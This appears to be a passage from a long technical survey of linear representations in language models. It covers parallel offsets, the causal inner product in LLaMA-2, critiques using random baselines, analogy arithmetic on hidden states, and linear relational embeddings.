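Even if the statistics of text completely determined a model's output probabilities, they would not determine its vectors. Suppose the third coordinate of every final hidden state is zero. Then the third coordinate of the unembeddings never affects a score. In one model, the unembedding differences king − queen and man − woman could both be (0, 2, 0). In another model with identical outputs, they could be (0, 2, 5) and (0, 2, −5), so their cosine would be −0.72 instead of 1.

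*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two models always give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map relates the parts of their vectors that affect the output. Some linear properties therefore hold either in all models with a given output distribution or in none.

The main example is a text followed by a question, such as "Is the text written in English?". In some models, multiplying the hidden state for the text alone by a matrix and adding a constant vector may give the hidden state for the text and question together, at least in the part relevant to the answer. If this is true of one model, it is true of every model with the same outputs, as long as the property concerns only the parts of the vectors that affect the output. A linear probe on the hidden state for the text alone can then recover the answer in all of these models.

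The guarantee for parallel offsets is weaker. They are guaranteed to stay parallel across models only within the part of the space that affects the output, as the example with the third coordinate shows. Marconato and colleagues are therefore surprised that researchers so often see parallelograms when they plot whole vectors. They suggest that the vectors may leave little room for irrelevant distortions, or that the training algorithm or the architecture favours models without such distortions. The implicit bias that Jiang and colleagues describe would be one such influence.

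The theorem can explain why a property found in one good language model also appears in another, but not why either model has it. It applies equally to meaningless strings whose probabilities follow the right pattern. It also requires the two models to have identical output probabilities, which separately trained models only approximate.

### How linear structure develops during training

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give an account close to the PMI one, but also follow how the vectors develop during training. They use a table that records whether each word ever follows each context in the training text, but not how often. They argue that long training leads a next-token predictor to factorise a centred version of this table, and that the model learns the strongest directions first.

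In a small example with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", the strongest direction separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A recognisable category often corresponds to a combination of signs on several directions, so even here a concept need not have its own direction. The theory also assumes that vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words, far more than vectors in real models have.

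Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how parallel offsets become in a simpler setting. Their network learns about objects with two binary concepts, shape and colour. They compare the offset from circle to square among red objects with the same offset among blue ones. The two differ if the network also represents an interaction, which groups red squares with blue circles and blue squares with red circles. Let ν be the strength of the interaction relative to that of shape, with νₓ for the inputs and νᵧ for the targets the network has to predict. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the cosine between the two offsets ends up at

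(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

If the targets only label shape and colour, νᵧ is zero and the offsets become perfectly parallel. If the interaction is a quarter as strong as shape in both inputs and targets, the cosine ends at 0.6. Yang and colleagues point out that next-token targets can be noisy in this sense, so there is no general reason to expect a cosine of 1. The cosine can also rise above its final value during training, and in networks that start with very small weights it can stay close to 1 for a long time before falling.

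Real networks also apply a non-linear function to each neuron's input. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, two common types of non-linear function never make positively aligned offsets more parallel and generally make them less so. As predicted, when they removed the non-linear function from the last feedforward network in Google's Gemma 4, offsets between languages, such as from "man" to "hombre", became more parallel for all 18 language pairs. However, the accuracy of linear probes on new examples rose by only about one percentage point on average.

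Researchers also find directions for concepts that are not properties of words, such as whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn to distinguish true statements from false ones because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. In a set of articles in which annotators had marked whether events happened, two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance predicts. This is a PMI of about 1 in base 2, measured between the truth values of statements instead of between words.

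They then trained small transformers on sequences with two facts that were either both correct or both random. The models memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear distinction between true and false appeared only after about 7,500. In a simplified one-layer version, the model combines its memorised answer with the answer in the text, and the two partly cancel if they match, so a true statement leaves a shorter vector than a false one. A normalisation layer then rescales the vectors to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without this layer, no linear probe can separate the two classes in the simplified model. This result weighs against Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that linear structure doesn't depend on the architecture.

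### What binary concepts and log-linear outputs contribute

Several of these arguments assume that concepts have only two values, which makes linearity easier to obtain. A concept with two values has only one offset, so it has a direction as long as that offset stays the same when other concepts change.

Verb form is a concept with more than two values. If it acts independently of a verb's meaning, the offset walk → walked equals jump → jumped, and walk → walking equals jump → jumping. But the past-tense offset need not be parallel to the participle offset, so verb form as a whole may need a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace. The parallelogram therefore doesn't depend on concepts being binary, but inferring a single direction per concept from it does. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that co-occurrence statistics can even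 arrange a concept's values in a circle.

Log-linear outputs matter because they turn a statement about probabilities into one about vectors. This works only for the final hidden states and the unembeddings, whose dot products are the inputs to the softmax. For these vectors, the theory gives good reason to expect some shared offsets, though their strength depends on how much the concepts interact. The softmax arguments don't rule out a middle layer storing gender in a curved form that later layers make linear.

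Some evidence suggests that the training text affects whether relations between a subject and an object have linear structure. Lee and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 on linear relational embeddings, in which a matrix and a bias vector map the hidden state of a subject, such as a country, to the state that encodes a related object, such as its capital. These maps tended to work for facts whose subject and object often occur together in the training data, and to fail for facts whose subject and object rarely do. That fits an explanation based on co-occurrence, but models also learn frequent facts better, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the linear structure arises in the same way as word2vec's offsets.

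## What does the causal inner product establish, and for which layer?

Even if a transformer's unembeddings contain parallel offsets, it isn't obvious which vector to add to a hidden state to change the concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive that vector from the offsets. They begin with the log-linear formula for a transformer's output:

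P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final hidden state after the text x, γ(y) is the unembedding of the token y, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Hidden states and unembeddings have the same number of entries, but the formula multiplies them together and never adds them.

### Three claims about one concept

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They consider only concepts with two values, like male ⇒ female, and specify each one by its counterfactual word pairs, such as man/woman and king/queen. They assume that the value can be read from the word alone, so "king" always counts as male.

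Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Male ⇒ female and English ⇒ French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not, because a word can't become French and Russian at once. Separable concepts can still be correlated. Most nurses in a body of text may be women, but a text about a male nurse is possible.

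The paper then gives precise forms of the claims about displacements, probes and steering vectors:

- Subspace: the offsets of all pairs point the same way, so γ(queen) − γ(king) is a positive multiple of γ(woman) − γ(man). The lengths may differ, which makes this looser than the parallelogram.
- Measurement: a linear probe on λ(x) gives the log-odds of one value against the other, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
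- Intervention: adding some vector to λ(x) raises the odds of the target value and leaves the odds for every separable concept unchanged.

The measurement claim follows from the subspace claim. By the output formula, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If that offset is a multiple of a shared direction W, a probe with weights W gives the log-odds, up to a factor that depends on the pair. Such a probe predicts the model's choice between two next words, which is narrower than whether the text is about a woman. Its advantage over a trained probe is that W would not include the text's language as a clue to gender, which a trained probe could use if French texts were mostly about men.

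Intervention is harder because adding W itself to λ(x) generally also changes the log-odds for concepts separable from W. Adding any vector v changes the log-odds for each word pair by the dot product of v with that pair's offset, so v needs a positive dot product with W and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept separable from W.

### Finding the vector to add

Suppose vectors have two entries, the direction for male ⇒ female is W = (1, 1), and the direction for English ⇒ French is Z = (4, −1). Adding W to the hidden state raises the log-odds of female by W · W = 2, but also raises the log-odds of French by W · Z = 3. An attempt to turn "king" into "queen" would therefore affect the language more than the gender. Adding (0.25, 1) instead raises the log-odds of female by 1.25 and leaves those of French unchanged, since 0.25 × 4 − 1 = 0.

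The vector (0.25, 1) comes from the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which shows how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and how the entries vary together. In this example the matrix is diag(4, 1), so the entries have variances of 4 and 1 and are uncorrelated. Multiplying W by the inverse of this matrix divides W's first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

Using the covariance rests on an assumption about vocabulary. If someone picks a word at random from the model's list of tokens, knowing that it is French gives almost no information about whether it is masculine or feminine. Suppose every unembedding is xW + yZ, where x and y vary from word to word and are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix is then Var(x)WWᵀ + Var(y)ZZᵀ, which is exactly diag(4, 1) when the variances are 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying W by the inverse of this matrix gives a vector at right angles to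 Z for any non-zero variances. The assumption concerns a list in which each word appears once, but gender and language could well be correlated in running text.

A causal inner product is any way of measuring angles under which separable concepts are orthogonal (at right angles). The estimate of Park, Choe and Veitch is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

which gives ⟨W, Z⟩ = 4/4 − 1 = 0, whereas the ordinary cosine of W and Z is 0.51. To see how this unifies the three claims, halve the first entry of every unembedding and double the first entry of every hidden state. All the dot products stay the same, so the model's outputs do too. W becomes (0.5, 1), Z becomes (2, −1), and the steering vector (0.25, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The direction that reads gender and the vector that changes it are now identical, and both are orthogonal to Z. This rescaling is called whitening, because it gives the vocabulary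 the same variance in every direction.

Researchers have to choose an inner product because training doesn't determine one. Training depends only on the output probabilities, which are the same whether the angle between W and Z is 59 degrees or 90. Anyone who claims that two concepts are orthogonal therefore needs a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

The theorem behind the estimate requires as many mutually separable concepts as the vectors have entries, which is 4,096 in the model that Park, Choe and Veitch tested. Even with that many concepts, orthogonality leaves one number per dimension undetermined. The researchers say they have no principle for fixing these numbers and use the simplest choice.

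### The tests in LLaMA-2

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and 27 concepts, with 641 word pairs in total. According to the main text, 22 of the concepts come from BATS, the analogy test set. According to the more detailed list of sources in the appendix, only 18 concepts, with 398 pairs, come from BATS. GPT-4 generated most of the others, including the translations.

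To test whether a concept has a direction, Park, Choe and Veitch left out one word pair at a time, averaged the offsets of the remaining pairs, and measured how far the omitted pair's offset extended along that average. They compared the results with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the concept's own pairs were clearly more aligned with the average than the random pairs were. The exception was thing ⇒ part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

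They then computed the causal inner product between the directions of every two concepts. Most were close to zero. The exceptions were mainly between verb concepts or between language concepts. Capitalisation also had a noticeable inner product with the language pairs other than French ⇒ Spanish, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns while French and Spanish have similar rules.

The ordinary Euclidean inner product also did surprisingly well, making most of the separable concepts nearly orthogonal. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent, which in their analysis tends to make independent concepts almost orthogonal without whitening. But the causal inner product did better on word frequency (as in "bad" and "terrible"), whose direction overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the Euclidean one. In Google's Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product failed to reflect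 meaning, while the causal one still worked.

In a further test, the French ⇒ Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, separated the final hidden states of random French Wikipedia passages from those of Spanish ones, while the male ⇒ female direction did not. This test goes further than the analogy tests because the passages were not matched pairs and the network had to compute their hidden states from context.

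The intervention test used 15 prompts written by GPT-4, such as "Long live the", for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". Adding the steering vector for male ⇒ female raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king", but not those of "King" relative to "king". The capitalisation vector raised the odds of "King" but not those of "queen", and the French ⇒ Spanish vector affected neither. After "Long live the", a large enough addition of the male ⇒ female vector made "queen" the most likely next word.

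This test is less independent of the others than it looks. Adding the steering vector v changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is the same for all 15 prompts and can be calculated from the unembedding table without running the model. Only the ranking of words depends on the prompt. The result confirms that v is nearly orthogonal to the off-target offsets, but it can't show that earlier layers use the concept.

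### What the analogy pairs contribute

Gladkova and colleagues assembled BATS to test offsets in static word vectors, and the unembeddings are also static vectors. The direction test in LLaMA-2 is therefore close to an analogy test on a new set of vectors. It avoids the worst problem with 3CosAdd because it doesn't search for a nearest neighbour or exclude the input words. It also averages over many pairs and tests that average on a pair left out of it.

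But random word pairs are a weak baseline. *Analogies minus analogy test* used shuffled pairs to show that France → Beijing can be nearly as parallel to other country-capital offsets as France → Paris. Both would be more parallel to those offsets than random pairs are. So the LLaMA-2 test can show that a direction from countries to capitals exists, but not that the vectors match each country with its own capital.

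The mix of relations also makes success more likely. Of the 398 pairs from BATS, 291 are inflections, the most regular type in word2vec. The failed concept, thing ⇒ part, is a lexical relation, the least regular type. So the unembeddings seem to follow much the same pattern as word2vec. This supports a common origin in the statistics of text but provides little evidence about other kinds of concept.

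The 27 concepts aren't independent tests either. Six of them are all the pairings of four verb forms, and the offsets from "add" to "adding" and from "add" to "added" determine the one from "adding" to "added". The words also had to be single tokens, because a word that LLaMA-2 splits, such as "princess" into "prin" and "cess", has no unembedding of its own. This left only 11 male-female pairs and 5 pairs like "able" and "unable".

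*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) tests a different theory of linear representations on the same 27 concepts, so its agreement with the earlier paper is weaker support than results on new concepts would be.

### From pairs to hierarchies

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the framework to such cases in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They require that adding the vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats or mammals over birds. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with that vector.

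For hierarchies, the requirement also predicts that the vector for "mammal" equals the vector for "animal" plus a component orthogonal to it. For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). Moving along the first axis then changes how likely animals are without changing the relative probability of mammals and birds.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" uses WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to estimate vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. In Gemma-2B, the dot products between a concept's vector and words held out from the estimation were close to the predicted values, while those for random words were near zero. Adding the vector for plant ⇒ animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average. The log-odds for an off-target concept, reptiles against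 mammals, changed by −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds for individual pairs of words often moved substantially.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) connects this structure to word2vec. In word2vec vectors, the directions of greatest variance separate the broad branches of WordNet first and then the finer ones, and language models show the same pattern. The paper derives this pattern from co-occurrence statistics and concludes that such hierarchies don't need exactly orthogonal concept directions.

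### Would random vectors pass?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the orthogonality is close to inevitable. The cosine between two random d-dimensional vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. Two unrelated directions will therefore look orthogonal even if the model has learned nothing about them.

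Whitening strengthens the effect because it pushes the vectors of different tokens apart. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would then pass the test. Suppose tokens a, b and c lie along three axes and someone declares them a category, with a as a subcategory. If a category's vector is the average of its members, the category is at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the subcategory at (1, 0, 0). Their difference, (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), is exactly orthogonal to the category's vector. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately.

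Golechha and colleagues applied the published code to categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found similar orthogonality. They also found it with random, untrained unembeddings. Words for joy appeared orthogonal to sadness too, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

Kiho Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, their cosine was 0.22, well above the level for random vectors. The hierarchical theory can explain the positive cosine, since joy and sadness are both emotions and their vectors should therefore share a component. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the authors added some.

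One new baseline replaced each concept's parent with a random concept. The cosine between this random parent and the child minus the random parent was far from zero, which Park took as evidence against the objection. Lee and colleagues point out that a random parent almost automatically gives this result. If child c and random parent r are orthogonal, (c − r) · r is minus the squared length of r. If the vectors also have equal length, the cosine is −0.71, even without semantic structure.

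A more convincing baseline shuffles the unembeddings among the words, so that "mammal" becomes an arbitrary set of vectors within a larger arbitrary set called "animal". Orthogonality survived the shuffle, as Golechha and colleagues would expect. Each concept was then estimated from its own random 70% of words, so the words used for "mammal" were no longer all among those used for "animal". The real concepts kept their orthogonality, but the shuffled ones lost it, with cosines around −0.2. A plausible reason is that the animal words left out resemble those kept, unlike the vectors in an arbitrary set, so the vector for "animal" hardly depends on which words are used.

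For the original 27 concepts, the many near-zero inner products are weak evidence, because unrelated vectors would produce them too. The non-zero products are more informative, but shared words could explain some of them. If the vectors for "add", "adding" and "added" were random and equally long, the offsets from "add" to the other two would still have a cosine of about 0.5.

The objection has less force against the claim that concepts have directions at all. The average offset of a random list of word pairs would not predict the offset of a pair outside the list, but the average offset of a concept's word pairs did so for 26 of the 27 concepts. A random direction would also be unlikely to separate French passages from Spanish ones. It remains uncertain whether orthogonality reflects how the model organises its concepts.

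### Probes and displacements

The causal inner product is also relevant to whether researchers may use a probe's weights as a steering vector. Yao and colleagues argue that probe weights and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, because doubling the coordinates of the hidden states doubles a steering vector but halves the probe's weights.

No fixed linear rule for turning probes into displacements can work in both sets of coordinates, because applying it to the halved weights would give half the original displacement, when the correct answer is twice the original. Yao and colleagues prove more generally that no non-zero conversion works in all coordinates without some additional structure. An inner product supplies this structure. In the example above, multiplying the gender offset (1, 1), used as a probe, by the inverse covariance gives the displacement (0.25, 1).

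Yao and colleagues think the framework also contributes to the dispute over random vectors by making its inner product explicit. Because Park, Choe and Veitch state which inner product they use, critics can ask whether it is the right one. Many other studies compare probes with steering vectors by ordinary cosine similarity, which also assumes an inner product, but they don't state that assumption.

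Park, Choe and Veitch have since revised their account. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), they call adding a probe vector to a hidden state a "type mismatch". They also note that the earlier tests measured log-odds, which don't determine probabilities. The 2023 experiments already contained an example. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the largest addition of the male ⇒ female vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king", but "woman" gained more and became the most likely word, with "queen" second.

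Ideally, after "He is my", an intervention on gender would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged. The 2026 paper argues that no single flat geometry can capture this. Its method again multiplies the probe by an inverse covariance, but weights each token by its current probability instead of counting all tokens equally. It recomputes the matrix after every small step and adds a correction for when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. In Gemma-3-4B, this disturbed unrelated words less than adding the same vector directly. The supporting theorem assumes that all hidden states with the same probe reading give the concept the same probability, which the authors call a stringent requirement.

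### Only the final layer

Like the softmax arguments for parallel offsets, these derivations apply only to the final hidden state, which determines the log-odds through a dot product. A state in a middle layer still passes through further attention heads and feedforward networks, so the effect of adding a vector there can depend on the text, and the unembeddings alone don't describe it. Park, Choe and Veitch say they don't address intermediate layers, and the 2024 paper on hierarchies states that its whitening technique works only for the final layer.

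The theorems apply to the final layer, but researchers usually get their best results from probing and steering in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues regard this gap as an open problem and warn against citing the theorems to justify methods used at other layers. Although all layers of the residual stream have the same number of dimensions, carrying a direction from one layer to another requires an explicit map between them, as Yao and colleagues note. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies intermediate layers, including multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth", but it uses a different method.

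The framework can still be defended as a theory of the output. The final layer turns a model's internal state into a choice of words, and there the argument is exact. If the offsets are parallel and the covariance assumption holds, one set of word pairs supplies both a probe and a steering vector. The framework covers only concepts that a single next word can express. Golechha and colleagues give truthfulness and sycophancy as examples of concepts it can't define this way, and both are among the concepts researchers most often look for in the middle layers.

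## Does analogy arithmetic work on a transformer's hidden states?

The 2013 analogy test needs one vector per word, and a transformer can supply one at any layer. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) ran the test on Llama-2-7b, whose unembeddings Park, Choe and Veitch had studied. They put the same phrase before every word in a relation, such as "She travelled to" before countries and capitals, and recorded the hidden state at the word's last token. Then they computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest vector was Beijing's. On semantic analogies like this one, raw hidden states gave the right answer 47% of the time.

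This figure isn't comparable with word2vec's scores. Feucht and colleagues made the test easier by considering only the words in the relation's own list, whereas the word2vec tests searched a vocabulary of up to a million words. But they also made it harder by keeping the input words as candidates. When Linzen did that with word2vec, the nearest word was almost always one of the inputs.

A test on larger models was less encouraging. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, had several hundred people rate 4,048 analogies by how similar the relations in the two word pairs were. The relations included kind and example (flower : tulip) and cause and effect (joke : laughter). If good analogies form parallelograms, the cosine between the two pairs' offsets should predict the ratings. It did in GloVe's static word vectors,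 with a regression coefficient of 0.193. In the hidden states of four open models, the coefficients were only 0.03 to 0.09, and they were even lower when the states came from words in the complete analogy instead of isolated words.

Qwen3-235B had the lowest coefficient, yet raters preferred its answers, on average, to people's. So the parallelogram in the paper's title describes which analogies people like, and Liu and colleagues found little evidence that language models represent it internally. But their test could miss a shared offset. They combined results across layers, which could dilute a strong result from one layer, and many of their relations are lexical, the type with the least regular offsets in word2vec. A hidden state also contains information about a word's spelling, its grammar and the next token. If that information varies from pair to pair, it can hide an offset in meaning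 that the pairs share.

### Filtering hidden states through attention heads

Feucht and colleagues looked for a way to remove this interference. An attention head's attention pattern determines which earlier positions it reads from and, separately, two matrices determine what it copies. The value matrix V compresses the hidden state x at the earlier position, and the output matrix O expands the result back to full size before the head adds it to the residual stream. OVx is the part of x that the head would pass on if it attended to that position.

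Feucht and colleagues had previously identified "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a word from earlier in the text, and "token induction heads", which copy the exact token. To isolate meaning, they summed the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads and multiplied every hidden state by the result before doing the arithmetic. Accuracy rose from 47% to 80%. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as prompting the model with five worked examples.

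If L is the summed matrix, comparing Lu with Lv amounts to measuring the angle between u and v with uᵀLᵀLv in place of the ordinary dot product. The causal inner product also replaces the dot product, but Park, Choe and Veitch derived it from the spread of the vocabulary, while this one comes from the weights of heads inside the network. Feucht and colleagues had selected those heads for copying meanings, not for solving analogies, so the improvement isn't simply the result of fitting L to the test. Summing over all heads instead was less accurate on most tasks, though not on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. Keeping only the 256 strongest of L's 4,096 dimensions didn't reduce accuracy, which suggests that the relevant information occupies a small part of the residual stream.

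The token heads' matrices reveal a different set of offsets, such as the one in coding − code + dance, which gives dancing. Plural nouns work with either set of heads, but verb forms such as search → searches work only with the token heads, possibly because verb agreement has little to do with meaning. The offset between two raw hidden states therefore seems to mix several offsets, some of which are much more regular than the combined one.

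Analogy arithmetic fails for some relations. No single offset can represent "opposite", because if the offset from "possible" to "impossible" is v, the offset from "impossible" to "possible" is −v, and v would have to equal its own negative. The arithmetic also fails, as it does in word2vec, when many words share one answer, as in the relation between a word and its first letter. Feucht and colleagues suggest that other relations, such as the one between states and their national parks, may be too complex for the model to encode as offsets.

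Present participles are harder to explain. The relation is one-to-one and among those word2vec handles better, yet the arithmetic was less accurate for it than for capitals, and the wrong answer was often one of the question words. So even with filtering, the offset can still fail to move the result away from the inputs, as it did in earlier work. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model itself does this arithmetic. Attention heads read from these parts of the hidden state, but nobody tested how changing a state affects what the model does.

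### Swapping a word in a fixed sentence

The arithmetic also works on whole sentences if they are similar enough. Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and read the hidden state at the full stop. They kept the input sentences among the candidates in response to Linzen's criticism.

One proposed explanation for the offsets is a formula in which a sentence's state is a sum of terms, each combining a word with its grammatical slot. Subtracting one sentence's state from another's cancels the terms they share, so changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" should produce the same offset in every sentence. In ModernBERT, a transformer that produces sentence embeddings, the offsets for a given swap had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the embedding models and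 more than 60% in large language models such as Qwen3-8B.

A cosine of 0.89 is far above anything in word2vec, but it comes from an easier test. Each comparison swaps the same two words in different surroundings, so the offsets agree if a word contributes about the same amount to every sentence. These sentences don't test whether different pairs of words share an offset, which is the claim behind the king and queen analogy.

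### An offset that the model adds by itself

To find out whether a transformer uses an offset, researchers have to observe its computation as it answers a question and then intervene in that computation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did both in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, mainly using GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers. They tracked its computation with the logit lens, which treats a hidden state from an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and scores every token against it. The top-scoring token roughly indicates what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

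One prompt contained another country's capital as an example, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. The early layers decoded to nonsense. The top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward. On average, the subject of the question also appeared before the answer in models of up to 176 billion parameters. The same order appeared when the task was to capitalise a word or put a verb into the past tense.

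The feedforward network in layer 19 made the switch by adding a single vector to the residual stream. If that vector works like a word2vec offset, it should also turn other countries into their capitals. To test this, Merullo and colleagues used prompts that made the model output a country without hinting at capitals. The prompts repeated strings such as "table mug free China", which led the model to continue with "China". They then replaced the outputs of the last six feedforward networks with the vector from the Poland prompt. They did the same for capitalisation and past tense, again with a vector from a single prompt.

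The right capital became the top token 21.3% of the time, the capitalised word 53.5% and the past tense 7.8%. More often, the vector raised the answer's rank without making it the top token. The right capital rose from about 10th to about 3rd among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens, and the past tense rose from about 7th to 3rd. For about 37% of countries, the vector had no real effect.

This is much stronger evidence than a parallelogram in a table of vectors, because the vector came from the model's own computation and changed its output in an unrelated text. As in the steering test on LLaMA-2, adding a fixed vector to the final hidden state changes a given token's score by the same amount whatever the text, although the final normalisation and the attention heads in the last layers complicate this a little. A vector that raises the score of "Beijing" after "China" therefore raises it after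 "Armenia" too. The choice of capital must come mostly from the existing hidden state, which would explain why the right capital started out around 10th place. When the method failed, it sometimes produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The vector probably represents something like "a capital instead of a country", as the encyclopedic offsets in word2vec do, and doesn't store which capital goes with which country.

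Merullo and colleagues also tested whether subtracting the capitalisation vector reverses its effect, as it should if the vector is an offset. They took a task whose answers had to begin with a capital letter and removed the top third of the feedforward networks, which cut accuracy to 4.5%. Adding the vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting it reduced accuracy to zero because the model then favoured lower-case answers.

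Other results show the mechanism's limits. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the capitalisation vector worked well, but the vectors for capital cities and past tense had weak effects. Replacing one feedforward network instead of six improved the answer's rank but didn't bring it to the top, so the model probably builds up the change over several layers. When the prompt already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, the "Poland" stage disappeared, apparently because attention heads copied the answer directly. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, also relied on its feedforward networks more for changing a word than for copying it. Without 24 of them, its accuracy fell to 1% when it had to capitalise a colour word from the prompt, but by only 17% when it could copy the word unchanged.

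Merullo and colleagues also argue that the mechanism is specific to one-to-one relations, as in word2vec. They used the logit lens to examine six more relations in GPT-2 Medium. Three were many-to-one, meaning that several subjects can share an answer: names and nationalities, countries and languages, and animals and their kinds. In these, the subject never became prominent before the answer. It did for two one-to-one relations, adjectives and their opposites in un- and verbs and their third-person forms, but mostly didn't for noun plurals, which are also one-to-one. The model was right 73% of the time on nationalities and 71% on languages, compared with 12% on the un- adjectives, so it must have a way to answer many-to-one questions without this kind of addition.

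### A matrix instead of an offset

Linear relational embeddings can handle many-to-one relations, because they multiply by a matrix before adding a vector. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for them in GPT-J and two other transformers. For "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at the end of "Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Between the two lie many layers of non-linear computation. The hypothesis is that, for a given relation, all this computation comes close to

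o ≈ Ws + b

with the same matrix W and vector b for every musician.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, the first for an athlete's sport and the second for nationality, and two basketball players have the states (1, 2) and (1, −3). A matrix that keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero maps both states to (1, 0), so both can lead to "basketball". Adding the same vector to both states would leave them as far apart as before.

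Hernandez and colleagues took W from the model instead of training it. The Jacobian J of a computation is a table of how much each entry of the output changes when someone slightly changes each entry of the input. Near a particular subject state s₀, the model's computation F is approximately

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

which has the form Ws + b, with W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀. They averaged W and b over eight subjects. The resulting map had roughly the right direction but changed too little from one subject to the next, so they multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

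They tested the method on 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts. Some relations were factual, like athletes and their sports, and others concerned common sense, language or stereotypes, such as the gender associated with an occupation. In 48% of the relations, the linear map recovered the right object for a majority of subjects. They also measured faithfulness, which is how often the map and the full model have the same top prediction. Faithfulness was about 93% for superlatives, about 85% for capitals and between 41% and 46% for people's occupations. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method they tried got above 6%, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of dozens of companies.

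They also compared the full map with a word2vec offset, which drops the matrix and adds the average of o − s over the examples to each new subject's state. The offset was less faithful in every category of relation, probably in part because it can't represent many-to-one relations. But s and o also come from different layers and token positions, which may encode the same information along different axes. An offset can't convert between those axes as a matrix can, so this comparison puts the offset at a greater disadvantage than the word2vec test, where all the vectors come from one table.

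The map's success supports the claim that each possible answer has its own direction in the space of subject states, which is different from the claim about constant displacements. The score of an output token y is the dot product of its unembedding g(y) with Ws + b, which equals (Wᵀg(y)) · s plus a constant, so the direction for y is Wᵀg(y). The model's prediction is approximately the answer with the highest score. The linear relational embedding is therefore a set of linear probes taken from the model's own computation, including one for "trumpet" and one for "guitar".

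An intervention tested whether the model relies on these directions. To make it answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues took the final state o′ that leads to "guitar" for another musician and calculated the change in the subject's state that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W, since the weak ones add mostly noise. Adding Δs made the intended object the model's top prediction 81% of the time, averaged over relations. They chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to maximise this rate. For almost every relation, the map was better at editing answers than at predicting them. An offset works here, but it leads from one musician to another who plays a different instrument, while the word2vec offset would lead from a musician to the instrument.

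The maps can also read out information that the model isn't using for its answer. In one test, each prompt contained a false statement twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then the beginning of the same sentence. GPT-J completed only 2% of these prompts with the true answer. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the relation's map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

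### Why relations differ

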